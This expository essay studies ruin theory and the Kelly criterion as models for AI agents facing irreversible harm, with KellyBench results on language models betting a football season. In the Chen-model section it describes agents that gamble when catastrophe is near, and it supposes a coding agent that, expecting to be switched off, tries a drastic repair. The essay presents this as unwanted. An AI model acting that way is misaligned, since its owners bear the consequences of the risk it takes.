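# Where the analogy between financial ruin and AI catastrophe breaks down

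## The theory of ruin and its use as a model for AI agents

Ruin theory is the branch of probability that studies how gamblers, investors and insurers run out of money. *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk* (Whelan, 2025) traces the field's oldest problem to an exchange between Pascal and Fermat in the seventeenth century. Filip Lundberg, a Swedish actuary, developed a version of the problem for insurers in 1903. Ruin means reaching a level of wealth, called the ruin threshold, at which play must stop for good. For a gambler, this threshold is usually zero. The money a bettor has available to stake is called the bankroll.

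People who work on AI have borrowed the theory because an AI agent can also take an irreversible action. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) groups financial decisions with autonomous driving and medical treatment as fields where two actions can have the same average result but very different worst results. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) lists classical ruin analysis among the literatures closest to its subject. The informal version of the argument appears in a comment on the online post *when betting consider non ergodicity and absorbing states*. The commenter calls the invention of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas) a possibly fatal experiment with one or a few tries, and adds that a player has to stay in the game to win.

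For a gambler that is sound advice. Whether it helps the designer of a learning system depends on what the mathematics takes as given.

### The gambler's ruin formula

Take a gambler with $n$ units of money who bets one unit at a time at even money, so that a win adds a unit and a loss removes one. Each bet wins with probability $p$, independently of the others. Write $R_n$ for the chance of ruin, starting from $n$ units. One bet later the gambler has either $n+1$ or $n-1$ units, and so

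$$R_n = p\,R_{n+1} + (1-p)\,R_{n-1}.$$

Powers solve this equation: $r^n$ fits whenever $pr^2 - r + (1-p) = 0$, which has the roots $1$ and $\rho = (1-p)/p$. Two facts about the ends of the game settle the rest. A gambler with nothing is already ruined, so $R_0 = 1$, and a gambler who retires on reaching a target $T$ is safe there, so $R_T = 0$. For any $p$ other than one half the result is

$$R_n = \frac{\rho^n - \rho^T}{1 - \rho^T}.$$

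If the game favors the gambler, $\rho$ is below 1, and as the target recedes to infinity the formula shrinks to $R_n = \rho^n$.

With a 60% chance of winning, $\rho$ is two-thirds. A gambler who starts with 10 units and never retires goes broke with probability $(2/3)^{10}$, about 1.7%. With 20 units, the probability is 0.03%. The exponent is the number of starting units because the gambler must fall one unit below the start, then one below that, and so on until all the units are gone, and each fall has a two-thirds chance of ever happening. Staking half as much per bet has the same effect as starting with twice as many units, which is why small stakes are so effective at preventing ruin in a favorable game.

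The risk of ruin depends heavily on the gambler's edge, though. In a fair game the chance of reaching the target is $n/T$, so a gambler who never retires is certain to go broke. Even in a favorable game, ruin can remain likely enough to matter. In Whelan's example, a gambler who has a 50.5% chance of winning each bet and stakes 1% of the starting money still has a 13.5% chance of eventual ruin. The risk also depends on the shape of the payoffs. Suppose an investor risks 1% of the starting capital on each trade, expects a 1% return on that stake and hopes to triple the money. The chance of ruin is 13% if wins and losses are the same size, but 64% if a win pays twenty times the stake and is correspondingly rare. In an unfavorable game the advice about small stakes reverses. Larger bets do better because the gambler makes fewer of them, which gives the house's edge less time to accumulate.

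### The Kelly rule

A gambler who always bets one unit is safe but gains slowly. *The Kelly Criterion*, a web page hosted at Stanford, gives the example of starting with 100 dollars and betting on 300 tosses of the 60/40 coin, where flat one-dollar bets earn 60 dollars on average. Betting everything each time maximizes the expected bankroll but almost always ends in ruin. In an example from Ferguson's *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, twenty all-in bets on a coin that wins two times in three multiply the expected fortune by 315. That average comes entirely from the 0.03% of cases in which the bettor wins every toss, and in the other 99.97% the bettor is left with nothing.

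Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, looked at betting a fixed fraction $f$ of the bankroll. After $W$ wins and $L$ losses the starting money has grown by the factor $(1+f)^W(1-f)^L$. Over a long run the share of wins settles at $p$, so the logarithm of the bankroll grows per bet by

$$g(f) = p\log(1+f) + (1-p)\log(1-f).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f = 2p-1$, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. For the 60/40 coin, this is 20% of the bankroll. This is the even-money case of the Kelly rule, which is to stake the fraction of the bankroll that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth.

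| Stake, as a share of the bankroll | Long-run growth per bet | Growth of the average per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 2.0% | 4% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 40% | −0.2% | 8% |
| 100% | broke at the first loss | 20% |

A bettor who bets the Kelly stake on a coin that wins 60% of the time turns 100 dollars into about 42,000 after 300 tosses with the expected 180 wins. At twice the Kelly stake, the bettor slowly loses money, even though average wealth across all possible sequences of tosses grows by 8% a bet.

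A Kelly bettor who stakes a fifth of the bankroll on each bet keeps four-fifths after a loss, so no finite number of losses brings the bankroll to zero. As Ferguson points out, this argument requires money that can be divided without limit. With a one-dollar minimum bet, fourteen straight losses reduce 100 dollars to 4.40, and a fifth of that is less than the minimum.

It also needs the threshold to be exactly zero. Another commenter under the same post insists that the risk of ruin with Kelly is "still exactly 0", which is true for that threshold but false for any higher one. *Fortune's Formula on The Kelly Criterion*, a set of reading notes on a popular book, gives the rule of thumb that a Kelly bettor's chance of ever falling to $1/n$ of the starting bankroll is $1/n$. We can check this for the 60/40 coin. At a 20% stake, the expected value of one divided by the bankroll stays constant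 from bet to bet ($0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1$), so the chance of ever dropping to half the starting money is between 40% and 50%. A bettor whose creditors close the account at half therefore faces that chance of ruin even when following the rule perfectly.

### Reserves and repeated risks

Insurers face the same problem, with money coming in steadily and going out in lumps. *M8 Ruin Models* (Chen, 2026), a set of University of Melbourne lecture notes, defines the insurer's surplus at time $t$ as $u + ct - S(t)$, where $u$ is the initial reserve, $c$ is the constant rate of premiums, and $S(t)$ is the total of claims so far. Ruin occurs when the surplus falls below zero. If premiums exceed expected claims, Lundberg's inequality caps the chance of this ever happening at $e^{-Ru}$, where $R$ depends on the premium margin and on how claim sizes vary. Suppose claims follow an exponential distribution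 and premiums run 25% above expected claims. A reserve of ten average claims then leaves an 11% chance of ruin, twenty leave 1.5%, and thirty leave 0.2%. As in the gambler's formula, each equal addition to the reserve divides the chance of ruin by a constant factor. This is part of the reasoning behind legal capital requirements. But the exponential bound requires light-tailed claims, meaning that very large claims become rare at least exponentially fast. For heavy-tailed claims, *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) cites the classical result that the chance of ruin with a large reserve $u$ is roughly proportional to the chance of a claim above $x$, integrated over every $x$ from $u$ upward. If the chance of a claim above $x$ shrinks like $1/x^2$, that integral shrinks like $1/u$, so doubling a large reserve only halves the chance of ruin.

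Reserves make repeated risk bearable; without them, small risks compound. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin over a thousand actions is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a risk of only about one in 100,000 per action.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, write the general case as a product. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance of falling into an absorbing state at step $t$ (a state that cannot be left once entered), the chance of still being outside after $t$ steps is

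$$(1-\varepsilon_0)(1-\varepsilon_1)\cdots(1-\varepsilon_{t-1}).$$

If every $\varepsilon_t$ stays above some fixed positive number, however small, the product goes to zero. If the risks shrink fast enough, the product stays above zero. For example, a risk that starts at 0.1% and halves at every step adds up to less than 0.2% over an unlimited future. Shrinking risk is also why the favored gambler with 10 units can play forever and go broke only 1.7% of the time. This protection depends on the bankroll's tendency to grow, because a bigger bankroll makes ruin on the next stretch of bets less likely.

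A modeler's assumptions can also make eventual ruin certain. *SafetyDrift* (2026) treats an AI agent's run as a chain of risk levels that ends in an absorbing state, "violated". In that model, every unsupervised agent eventually violates safety with probability 1, because the model assumes that an agent's risk level can rise but never fall. Estimates over a limited number of steps are more informative. An agent at the "mild" level has an estimated 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the "critical" level, because mild-risk runs often jump straight to a violation.

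### Agents that learn by trying

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions and improves its choices from what it observes. It takes some actions, called exploration, partly to find out what they do.

Classical betting theory leaves out the risk of exploration. Ferguson considers a bettor who has no idea how a coin is weighted. The bettor stakes nothing on the first toss, then stakes a third of the bankroll on the second if the first was a win. This bettor can learn about the coin without risking any money, but most learning agents can find out what an action does only by taking it.

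The simplest model of such an agent is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown payoffs. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, add a ruin threshold to it. The agent starts with a budget $B$, each pull adds or subtracts up to one unit, and play stops permanently when the budget reaches zero. *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages* (2023) uses the version in which each pull wins or loses exactly one unit. This version is the gambler's ruin problem, except that the gambler chooses which of several coins to bet on and doesn't know their odds.

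Exploring to find the better arm can raise an agent's risk of ruin. Suppose an agent starts with 10 units and wins or loses one unit on each pull, with one arm winning 60% of the time and the other 40%. If it knew the better arm and pulled only that one, its chance of ruin would be 1.7%. If it spends its first ten pulls on the worse arm and then switches for good, the chance is 8.1%. Those ten pulls lose only two units on average, but they come when the budget is small. With 20 units at the start, the same ten pulls raise the risk from 0.03% to 0.14%, so an agent with a larger reserve can explore with less risk of ruin.

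Riou and colleagues prove that no policy avoids this loss on every problem. In ordinary bandit problems, a good algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning that the gap between what the agent earned and what the best policy would have earned grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average gap per round shrinks to zero. No algorithm achieves this in the survival version. An agent that has yet to identify the best arm runs a higher risk of early ruin than one that knows it, and early ruin forfeits every later round. In the example, the extra risk is about 6.4 percentage points and the better arm earns 0.2 units a pull, so the expected loss is about 13,000 units over a million rounds and twice that over two million. Riou and colleagues do construct a policy that nobody can improve on one problem without making it worse on another.

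A bandit agent that goes broke loses its own future earnings. AI researchers usually worry about a broader kind of harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, from an attack on critical infrastructure down to a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. Such harm does not necessarily stop the agent that caused it.

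Plaut and colleagues observe that most learning algorithms with proven guarantees learn by more or less trying everything to find what works. The guarantees hold because the theorems rest on assumptions that rule out catastrophe. In some models the agent's actions have no lasting effect on the world. In others they do, but either every action is reversible or someone resets the agent at the start of each episode. Judging an algorithm by sublinear regret relies on the same assumption. An algorithm that makes a thousand bad mistakes in a million rounds has an error rate of 0.1%, which looks excellent if each mistake does a bounded amount of harm and the next round goes ahead as usual. If any one of the thousand can be fatal, the average is the wrong measure. Plaut and colleagues replace the sum of payoffs with the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round.

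The simulations of Shaik and Venkataraman show how much depends on the assumption that losses can be repaired. In one of their tasks, a robot arm repositions objects on a table while the goals move closer to the edge. For agents that learned without resets, the share of runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. Agents that got regular resets had no such runs. The researchers then built an otherwise identical task with a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects went over the edge as often as before, but no run ended in a permanent loss, so the difficulty of the task did not cause the permanent losses.

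One method tested on a simpler navigation task learned a model of its surroundings and eventually found a fast path across the trap on which it was never caught, but it had fallen in while exploring. In a simulator, the next run starts fresh after such a failure, whereas an agent working in the real world may have only one run.

### The assumptions and a test

The results for gamblers and insurers rest on assumptions that are close to true at a card table but may be false elsewhere. The 60/40 coin makes it easy to see how each assumption contributes to the results.

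- Wealth is one number. The chance of ruin depends on $n$ and nothing else, so two gamblers with 10 units are in the same danger whatever their histories.
- The bettor can see that number. Someone who believes the bankroll is twice its real size, and stakes 20% of the imagined sum, is really staking 40% and slowly losing money.
- Wealth is fungible, or exchangeable: a gain of one kind can make good a loss of another. The ruin formula lets any win cancel any loss.
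- The bettor knows the odds. If the coin is in fact fair, ruin from 10 units is certain, not a 1.7% risk, and Ziemba, a finance scholar, warns that Kelly betting is very sensitive to such errors.
- The bettor knows the ruin threshold. If play really ends at 5 units and not at zero, a gambler with 10 units has 5 to lose, and the chance of ruin is 13%.

An AI agent can violate any of these assumptions, often several at once. A lesson from ruin theory still applies if its derivation does not rely on an assumption the agent violates.

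The argument that repeated risks compound applies to AI agents as well as gamblers. If ruin is permanent and the risk per step does not shrink toward zero, the chance of survival falls toward zero over many steps. This holds even for an agent with no bankroll, although calculating the danger requires knowing the risk per step. The 20% stake is harder to carry over, because its derivation uses the odds, the size of the bankroll and the freedom to bet any fraction of it. Kelly wrote in 1956 that it was essential for the bettor to be able to reinvest profits and vary the amount staked. His counterexample is a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest the winnings. That gambler should bet the whole dollar every time on whatever has the highest expected return, a policy that would eventually ruin a gambler who reinvested his winnings.

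A lesson that fails the test may still be true in the new case. An agent with unknown odds and no visible bankroll may well be right to act cautiously, but the gambler's formula no longer justifies that caution and cannot be used to calculate how much is appropriate.

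## Language models betting on a football season

A football bettor satisfies four of the five assumptions behind the ruin formulas. The bankroll is one sum of money, the bettor can check it at any time, a win on one match can offset a loss on another, and play ends at zero. The fifth assumption, that the odds are known, fails because the true probability that Burnley will beat Manchester City is unknown, and a bookmaker's price is only one estimate of it. People also go broke when they know the odds, and an experiment with a coin gives some idea of how often.

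### Bettors who knew the odds

Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were economics and finance students or young employees of finance firms. The instructions stated in bold type that the coin had a 60% chance of coming up heads. Players could bet any part of their balance on either side, and they kept their final balance, up to a cap of $250. They learned of the cap only when they placed a bet that could reach it.

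Twenty-eight percent of the players went bust, which Haghani and Dewey define as finishing with less than two dollars. Another 21% reached the cap or came close to it. In simulations, a player who always bets a fixed share of the balance, anywhere from 10% to 20%, reaches the cap about 95% of the time.

The average stake was 15% of the balance, below the 20% that the Kelly rule gives for this coin, but the players bet erratically. Eighteen staked everything on a single flip, and a few of those bet on tails. Some raised their stakes after losses to win the money back. Only five had heard of the Kelly rule, and one of them merely broke even after about 100 flips. A modest average stake doesn't protect a player from ruin, because losing one all-in bet ends the game.

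### Twenty-five simulated seasons

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tests language models instead of students, and doesn't tell them the probability of winning each bet. The company General Reasoning published the benchmark in April 2026. It simulates the 2023/24 English Premier League season. An agent starts with £220 and works through 120 matchdays. On each one, it sees the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds, and bets on a match's result or on whether it will have more than 2.5 goals. The agent then receives the results and updated player statistics. It can write and run forecasting programs on match records going back to 1993, but it has no internet access. A full season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls.

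The reward for a matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll,

$$r_t = \log\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t},$$

where $W_t$ is the bankroll before that day's bets. Over a season these rewards add up to the logarithm of final wealth divided by initial wealth, so the best strategy for the benchmark is the Kelly strategy. A bankroll of zero corresponds to a reward of minus infinity.

Grady and colleagues ran five language models five times each: GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, and two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. All five lost money on average. Six of the 25 runs ended in ruin and three made a profit.

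| Language model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Ruined runs (of 5) | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 |

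The last column shows log loss, which is higher for worse forecasts. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, averaged over many forecasts. On the bets they placed, all five language models made worse forecasts than those implied by the bookmakers' odds.

Some of the losses had nothing to do with forecasting. Kelly staking came up in nearly every language model's reasoning, but in seven runs the agent wrote code for the Kelly rule and never called it when placing bets. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function in one run, then sent about fifty malformed commands in a row and never ran its forecasts. Another malformed command placed £251, or 98% of the bankroll, on Burnley against Luton. A different Kimi run overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked its whole bankroll on its last bet. One Gemini run placed thirteen bets totalling 38% of its bankroll on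 the second matchday and never recovered.

The forecasting errors were worst for the three newly promoted clubs. Luton had last played in the top division in 1992, so the records contained none of its matches in the Premier League. Burnley had been away for one season and Sheffield United for two. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for promoted teams. In one Kimi run, the agent calculated a 233% advantage in betting on Sheffield United, the weakest team in the league, because its program used the club's win rate over all the seasons on record. In a GLM-5 run, the agent found the gap in the Luton data on the first day and stopped betting on Luton's matches, but kept betting on the other two clubs.

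Agents often noticed errors without correcting them. In another GLM-5 run, the agent wrote three critiques of its own strategy. They correctly blamed a fixed 25% draw rate and too much weight on home advantage, but the agent changed neither. Runs in which the agent kept updating its strategy lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs in which it never did. But the stronger language models also updated more, so their other skills may explain as much of the gap as the updating does. In the most profitable Claude run, the agent made no changes to its strategy all season.

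For comparison, Grady and colleagues gave two people a week each to build a strategy. One, who had modeled football for two years, tested about 260 candidate statistics, kept fewer than ten, and gained 5.1% on only 39 bets. The other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%.

Somewhat newer language models did better in a different test. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches before they were played. Three of the four made money, with returns on the amount staked ranging from −18% for Claude to +10% for Grok. None had a better Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) than the betting market, though the best came within 0.002 of it. Favorites also did well in this tournament, and staking 100 dollars on the favorite in every match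 would have returned 10%. Claude mentioned the market's odds in every forecast and bet against the market's favorite 58% of the time.

This test can't show whether the newer models would avoid ruin. Each agent received a new allowance of 100 virtual dollars for every match, so a losing bet didn't reduce the amount it could bet on the next one.

### Objections to the benchmark

KellyBench covers a single season, and all 25 runs bet on the same matches, so they are much less informative than 25 independent seasons would be. The season was also unusual, with 3.28 goals per match against a historical average of 2.67, and 82 draws where 97 would be usual. An agent that tended to bet on draws would have done badly whatever its skill. Grady and colleagues accept the limitation but reply that one season was enough to expose many failures, and that a single run of a model like GPT-5.4 costs about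 2,000 dollars. When they resampled the daily returns from the Claude runs, about a third of the simulated seasons ended in profit. The human expert's strategy succeeded, but it had a 38% chance of losing money by its own probabilities. The order of the top few strategies could therefore easily be luck, though a 98% stake placed by a malformed command would be a failure in any season.

The bookmaker also takes a margin. The probabilities implied by the odds add up to about 105.3%, so a bettor who knows exactly as much as the market loses about 5% of every stake on average. Grady and colleagues answer that most of the language models lost more than 10%, and that the models' strategies were crude. The first point is weak. A bettor who matched the market and staked 5% of the bankroll on each of 115 bets, the average number for GPT-5.4, would lose about a quarter of the bankroll to the margin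 alone. The log losses are better evidence because they compare forecasts without counting payouts.

The models' strategies were crude, as measured by a 52-point scoring guide that experts from betting funds helped to write. The best language model, Claude, averaged 26.5%, while the human expert got 73.1%. Three more Claude runs with access to the guide scored 55.0% and lost only 0.7% on average.

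The benchmark also requires at least one bet per matchday, a rule Grady and colleagues included so that agents would work on their forecasts rather than sit out the season. The rule does little harm to an agent that has correctly concluded it should stop, because bets can be as small as a penny. Betting a penny on each of 120 matchdays would risk £1.20, about half a percent of the bankroll. One GPT-5.4 run compared its log loss with the market's (0.974 against 0.971), concluded that it had no advantage, and placed penny bets on 60% of matchdays.

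Finally, the agents lacked some information that the market had, such as late injury news. Grady and colleagues reply that bettors can blend their own probabilities with the bookmaker's, which already reflect that news. Bill Benter did this in a large computerized betting operation on Hong Kong horse races.

### The cost of a misjudged probability

How much does a wrong probability cost? For a Kelly bettor at fair odds, meaning odds without a margin, there is an exact answer. Let $q(x)$ be the market's probability for outcome $x$, so that a pound staked on $x$ pays back $1/q(x)$ pounds if $x$ happens. The bettor's own probabilities are $p(x)$, and the Kelly strategy is to divide the whole bankroll among the outcomes in those proportions. (For an even-money coin, putting 60% on heads and 40% on tails has the same effect as a 20% stake on heads.) If $x$ happens, the bankroll grows by the factor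 $p(x)/q(x)$. Write $p^*$ for the true probabilities. The expected growth of the logarithm per bet is then

$$g = \sum_x p^*(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = D(p^*\,\|\,q) - D(p^*\,\|\,p),$$

where

$$D(a\,\|\,b) = \sum_x a(x)\log\frac{a(x)}{b(x)}$$

is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities $b$ are from the probabilities $a$. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The first term is the market's error and the second is the bettor's error. A bettor with excellent forecasts still loses money if the market's are slightly better.

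If a coin lands heads 55% of the time and bets pay even money, the right stake is 10% of the bankroll. A bettor who believes the chance is 60% stakes 20%. The market's error, from treating 55% as 50%, is 0.0050, and the bettor's, from treating 55% as 60%, is 0.0051. The bettor's growth rate is the market's error minus the bettor's own, which is slightly below zero. Over 300 tosses with the expected number of heads, a bettor who starts with £100 and knows the true odds finishes with about £450, one who believes 60% finishes with £96, and one who believes 65% finishes with less than £1.

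The error affects the risk of ruin more than it affects growth. With the correct 10% stake, the bankroll has a 45% to 50% chance of ever falling to half its starting value. Although the game is favorable, an error of five percentage points, which raises the stake to 20%, makes that fall certain given enough tosses. This is because a bankroll whose logarithm has no upward drift eventually falls below any level above zero.

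The last column of the KellyBench table shows the same difference with the sign reversed, as the agent's error minus the market's on the bets it placed. At fair odds, full Kelly bets on GPT-5.4's forecasts would have shrunk the bankroll by about 1.6% per bet, leaving roughly 16% of it after 115 bets. This estimate is rough because it treats the bets as coming one after another. GPT-5.4 kept 92% of its bankroll on average, mostly because it bet much less than its forecasts implied.

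### Fractional Kelly

The usual remedy is fractional Kelly, which means staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. If the overconfident bettor in the example stakes half of the calculated 20%, the stake happens to be the correct 10%. If the forecast was right, however, the bankroll grows more slowly than it would with the full Kelly stake. For the 60/40 coin, half Kelly earns three-quarters of the maximum growth but reduces the chance of ever losing half the bankroll from 40–50% to 9–12%.

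Forecast errors in both directions don't cancel out for a bettor, who bets when the forecast is higher than the price implies. Those forecasts are disproportionately the ones that are too high. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, notes that treating estimates as true probabilities leads to overbetting, which raises risk and lowers returns. In Metel's tests on horse races, the highest returns came from a method that allowed for errors in the probabilities and staked much less than standard Kelly.

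How small should the fraction be? *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) derives an answer for small bets. Let $s^2$ be the typical squared size of the bettor's true advantage, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the error in estimating it, in the same units. Staking a fraction $f$ of the Kelly amount gives growth of roughly

$$g(f) = f s^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}f^2(s^2+\tau^2),$$

which is highest at

$$f = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}.$$

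If the error is typically as large as the advantage, the best fraction is one half. If it is three times as large, $\tau^2$ is nine times $s^2$ and the best fraction is one tenth. Full Kelly loses money whenever $\tau^2$ exceeds $s^2$. A Bayesian statistician would multiply the estimate by the same fraction to shrink it toward zero, so a bettor who has already shrunk the forecast should not cut the stake as well.

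Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, give another way to read the fraction. Staking a fraction $\lambda$ of the Kelly amount is the same as making a full Kelly bet on the probability

$$p' = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)q,$$

a weighted average of the bettor's probability and the market's. Half Kelly on a belief of 60%, against a market at 50%, is full Kelly on 55%. The weight also has a natural interpretation. If the bettor has learned from $t$ independent observations and the market from $t'$, then $\lambda = t/(t+t')$. For a team with no relevant record, $t$ is zero, so the bettor should adopt the market's probability and stake nothing.

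No single fraction of Kelly suits both a newly promoted club and one with thirty years of results. In the first match of the KellyBench season, newly promoted Burnley played the champions, Manchester City. The forecasting program in one Claude run gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning, while the odds implied 12.5%. Full Kelly on that forecast is £69 out of £220. The agent used quarter Kelly and staked £17, which it lost along with two smaller bets on the same match. Quarter Kelly saved it £52, but by the averaging formula, the stake still implied a 19% chance of a Burnley win. The run later recovered to almost its starting bankroll, after the agent replaced the program with one that pulled its forecasts toward the bookmakers' odds.

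Staking a smaller fraction also can't create an advantage. A bettor who knows no more than the market loses on average about 5% of each stake to the bookmaker's margin, and smaller stakes only slow the losses.

### How far the remedy helps a learning agent

In football betting, an agent can find out that it is overconfident without losing money, because results arrive every few days and it can score its forecasts on matches it did not bet on. If it does bet, an error on one match costs only the stake. But small errors can also matter, and they are slow to detect. It takes about 400 results to distinguish a 55% chance from a 60% chance with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors), and a Premier League season has 380 matches. An agent could therefore make the error in the coin example all season without being able to detect it from its results.

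Fractional Kelly helps during that time because the agent can scale its stake and can move its estimate toward the market's. Many actions outside betting allow neither. An agent that is 80% sure a confidential file is safe to email to a stranger cannot send a tenth of the email, and there is no market price for the risk that the recipient will misuse the file. The formula for the best fraction also requires an estimate of how large the agent's errors typically are. That estimate comes from a record of past forecasts and their outcomes, which does not exist for an event that has never happened.

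An agent that is uncertain about the odds should stake less, and the less evidence it has, the smaller the stake should be. This lesson carries over well when an agent repeats a similar action many times and each mistake is small and soon visible. The GPT-5.4 run that dropped to penny bets applied it about as well as anyone could. It could do so because its bankroll did not shrink while it waited and it could see its exact balance.

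## Whether an agent can see how close ruin is

An agent betting on football can check its balance before every bet, but a coding agent about to delete a database has no equivalent number to check. How close it is to a permanent loss depends on which copies of the data exist and whether anyone can undo the deletion, and the agent may be wrong about both.

When an agent can see how close it is to ruin, we can use theory to work out exactly how it should respond, though part of the answer is unwelcome.

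### A model with a visible distance

In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Yujiao Chen of MIT places an agent on a line of whole numbers. Its position $S$ works like a bankroll, and reaching zero or below is a catastrophe that the agent can never leave. At each step the agent chooses either a safe action, which changes $S$ by a fixed amount $s$, or a risky one, which adds $w$ with probability $p$ and otherwise subtracts $l$.

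The agent's reward is simply the change in its position, so it has no built-in dislike of risk. A reward one step later counts for a little less, by a factor $\beta$, which is 0.95 in the examples below. Catastrophe costs a fixed penalty. The value of a position, $V(S)$, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it always chooses well, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

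$$V(S) = \max\bigl\{\, s + \beta V(S+s),\;\; p\,[\,w + \beta V(S+w)\,] + (1-p)\,[\,-l + \beta V(S-l)\,] \,\bigr\}.$$

The first expression is the value of the safe action, and the second is the value of the risky one. Each adds an immediate reward to a continuation value, which is the future reward the agent can expect from the state it reaches. Chen solved the equation for 495 combinations of payoffs, probabilities and discount factors.

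In one published example, the agent gains on average from either action. The safe action adds 1, while the risky action adds 24 with probability 65% and subtracts 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. An agent that considered only the next reward would always take the risky action, but the best policy is to take the safe action in the 30 positions nearest zero and the risky action beyond them.

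The boundary is at 30 because a loss from there or below ends the game. For an agent at position 20, solving the equation gives the safe action a value of about 43, since the agent can walk up to 31 in eleven steps and then start gambling without risking immediate ruin. The risky action is worth about 14. It offers a larger gain now but carries a 35% chance of losing all later rewards and incurring a penalty of 100.

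The prospect of catastrophe affects the agent's values even far from zero. Chen compares how much value a loss removes with how much a win adds. In this example the ratio settles at about 2.23, close to the 2.25 that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people. Losses are larger than wins here, but that explains little of the ratio, which would still be 2.14 if they were the same size.

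### Gambling when ruin is close

In the other example, both actions lose on average. The safe action subtracts 16. The risky action adds 30 with probability 40% and subtracts 50 otherwise, for an average loss of 18. The penalty for catastrophe is now 100,000. The safe action loses two units less per step on average, and the best policy takes it in most positions, but takes the risky action in the 16 positions nearest zero.

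From position 10, the safe action leads to −6 and certain catastrophe on the next step, which is worth about −95,000 after discounting. The gamble is worth about −87,000. If it succeeds, the agent reaches 40 and can take two safe steps before it has to gamble again at 8. Both actions push the agent downward on average, and it eventually reaches zero under any policy. Gambling only postpones the penalty, but a later penalty counts for less because of discounting. In all 69 losing configurations that Chen tested, the agent gambled in the positions closest to catastrophe.

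Continuation value therefore produces both behaviors. In the favorable game, the agent has a future worth protecting. In the unfavorable game, the safe action near zero leaves the agent almost no future, so it is worth taking a risk for a small chance of a longer one.

Few owners would want an agent to apply the second lesson in the real world. An agent that gambles at 10 and loses ends at −40. In the model, the penalty for this is 100,000, the same as for ending at −6, though −40 may be much worse for whoever has to deal with the consequences. By the same reasoning, a coding agent that expected to fail its task and be switched off would try a drastic repair with a small chance of working. The result also depends on the agent having only two actions. If it could hand the job back for a penalty of 50,000, it would do so at position 10 rather than gamble.

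A program that starts with no information about the payoffs can learn both behaviors. Chen used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each position by trial and error, and the learned values closely matched the exact ones. The program received its exact position at every step and had 500,000 training runs. In the losing game, nearly all of those runs ended in catastrophe.

### Keeping a budget above zero

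In a survival bandit, play stops when the budget runs out. The agent sees its budget but has to learn the odds, which makes the problem somewhat closer to real deployments. *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined* (Perotto, Vakili and colleagues, 2021) tested standard algorithms on ten arms whose chances of winning ranged from 45% to 55%. Each agent started with 10 units and won or lost one unit per pull.

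An agent that always pulled the best arm survived 5,000 rounds in 86% of runs. UCB1, a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to arms it has tried little, survived in only 25%, because it spent much of its small budget on exploration. Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, survived in 36%, about the same as a crude rule that always picks the arm with the best average so far (35%), even though Thompson sampling has far better guarantees when ruin is impossible.

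An agent that can see its budget can do better by changing its aim over time. Riou and colleagues recommend surviving first and maximizing earnings later, which can require different arms. Suppose one arm wins one unit 20% of the time, loses one 10% of the time and otherwise leaves the budget unchanged, while another wins one 60% of the time and loses one 40% of the time. The second earns twice as much per pull on average, but an agent that starts with 10 units and pulls only that arm has a 1.7% chance of ruin, compared with 0.1% for the first. The agent should therefore start with the first arm and switch once it has built up a reserve. If its budget exceeds the number of rounds left, it can't be ruined and can explore freely.

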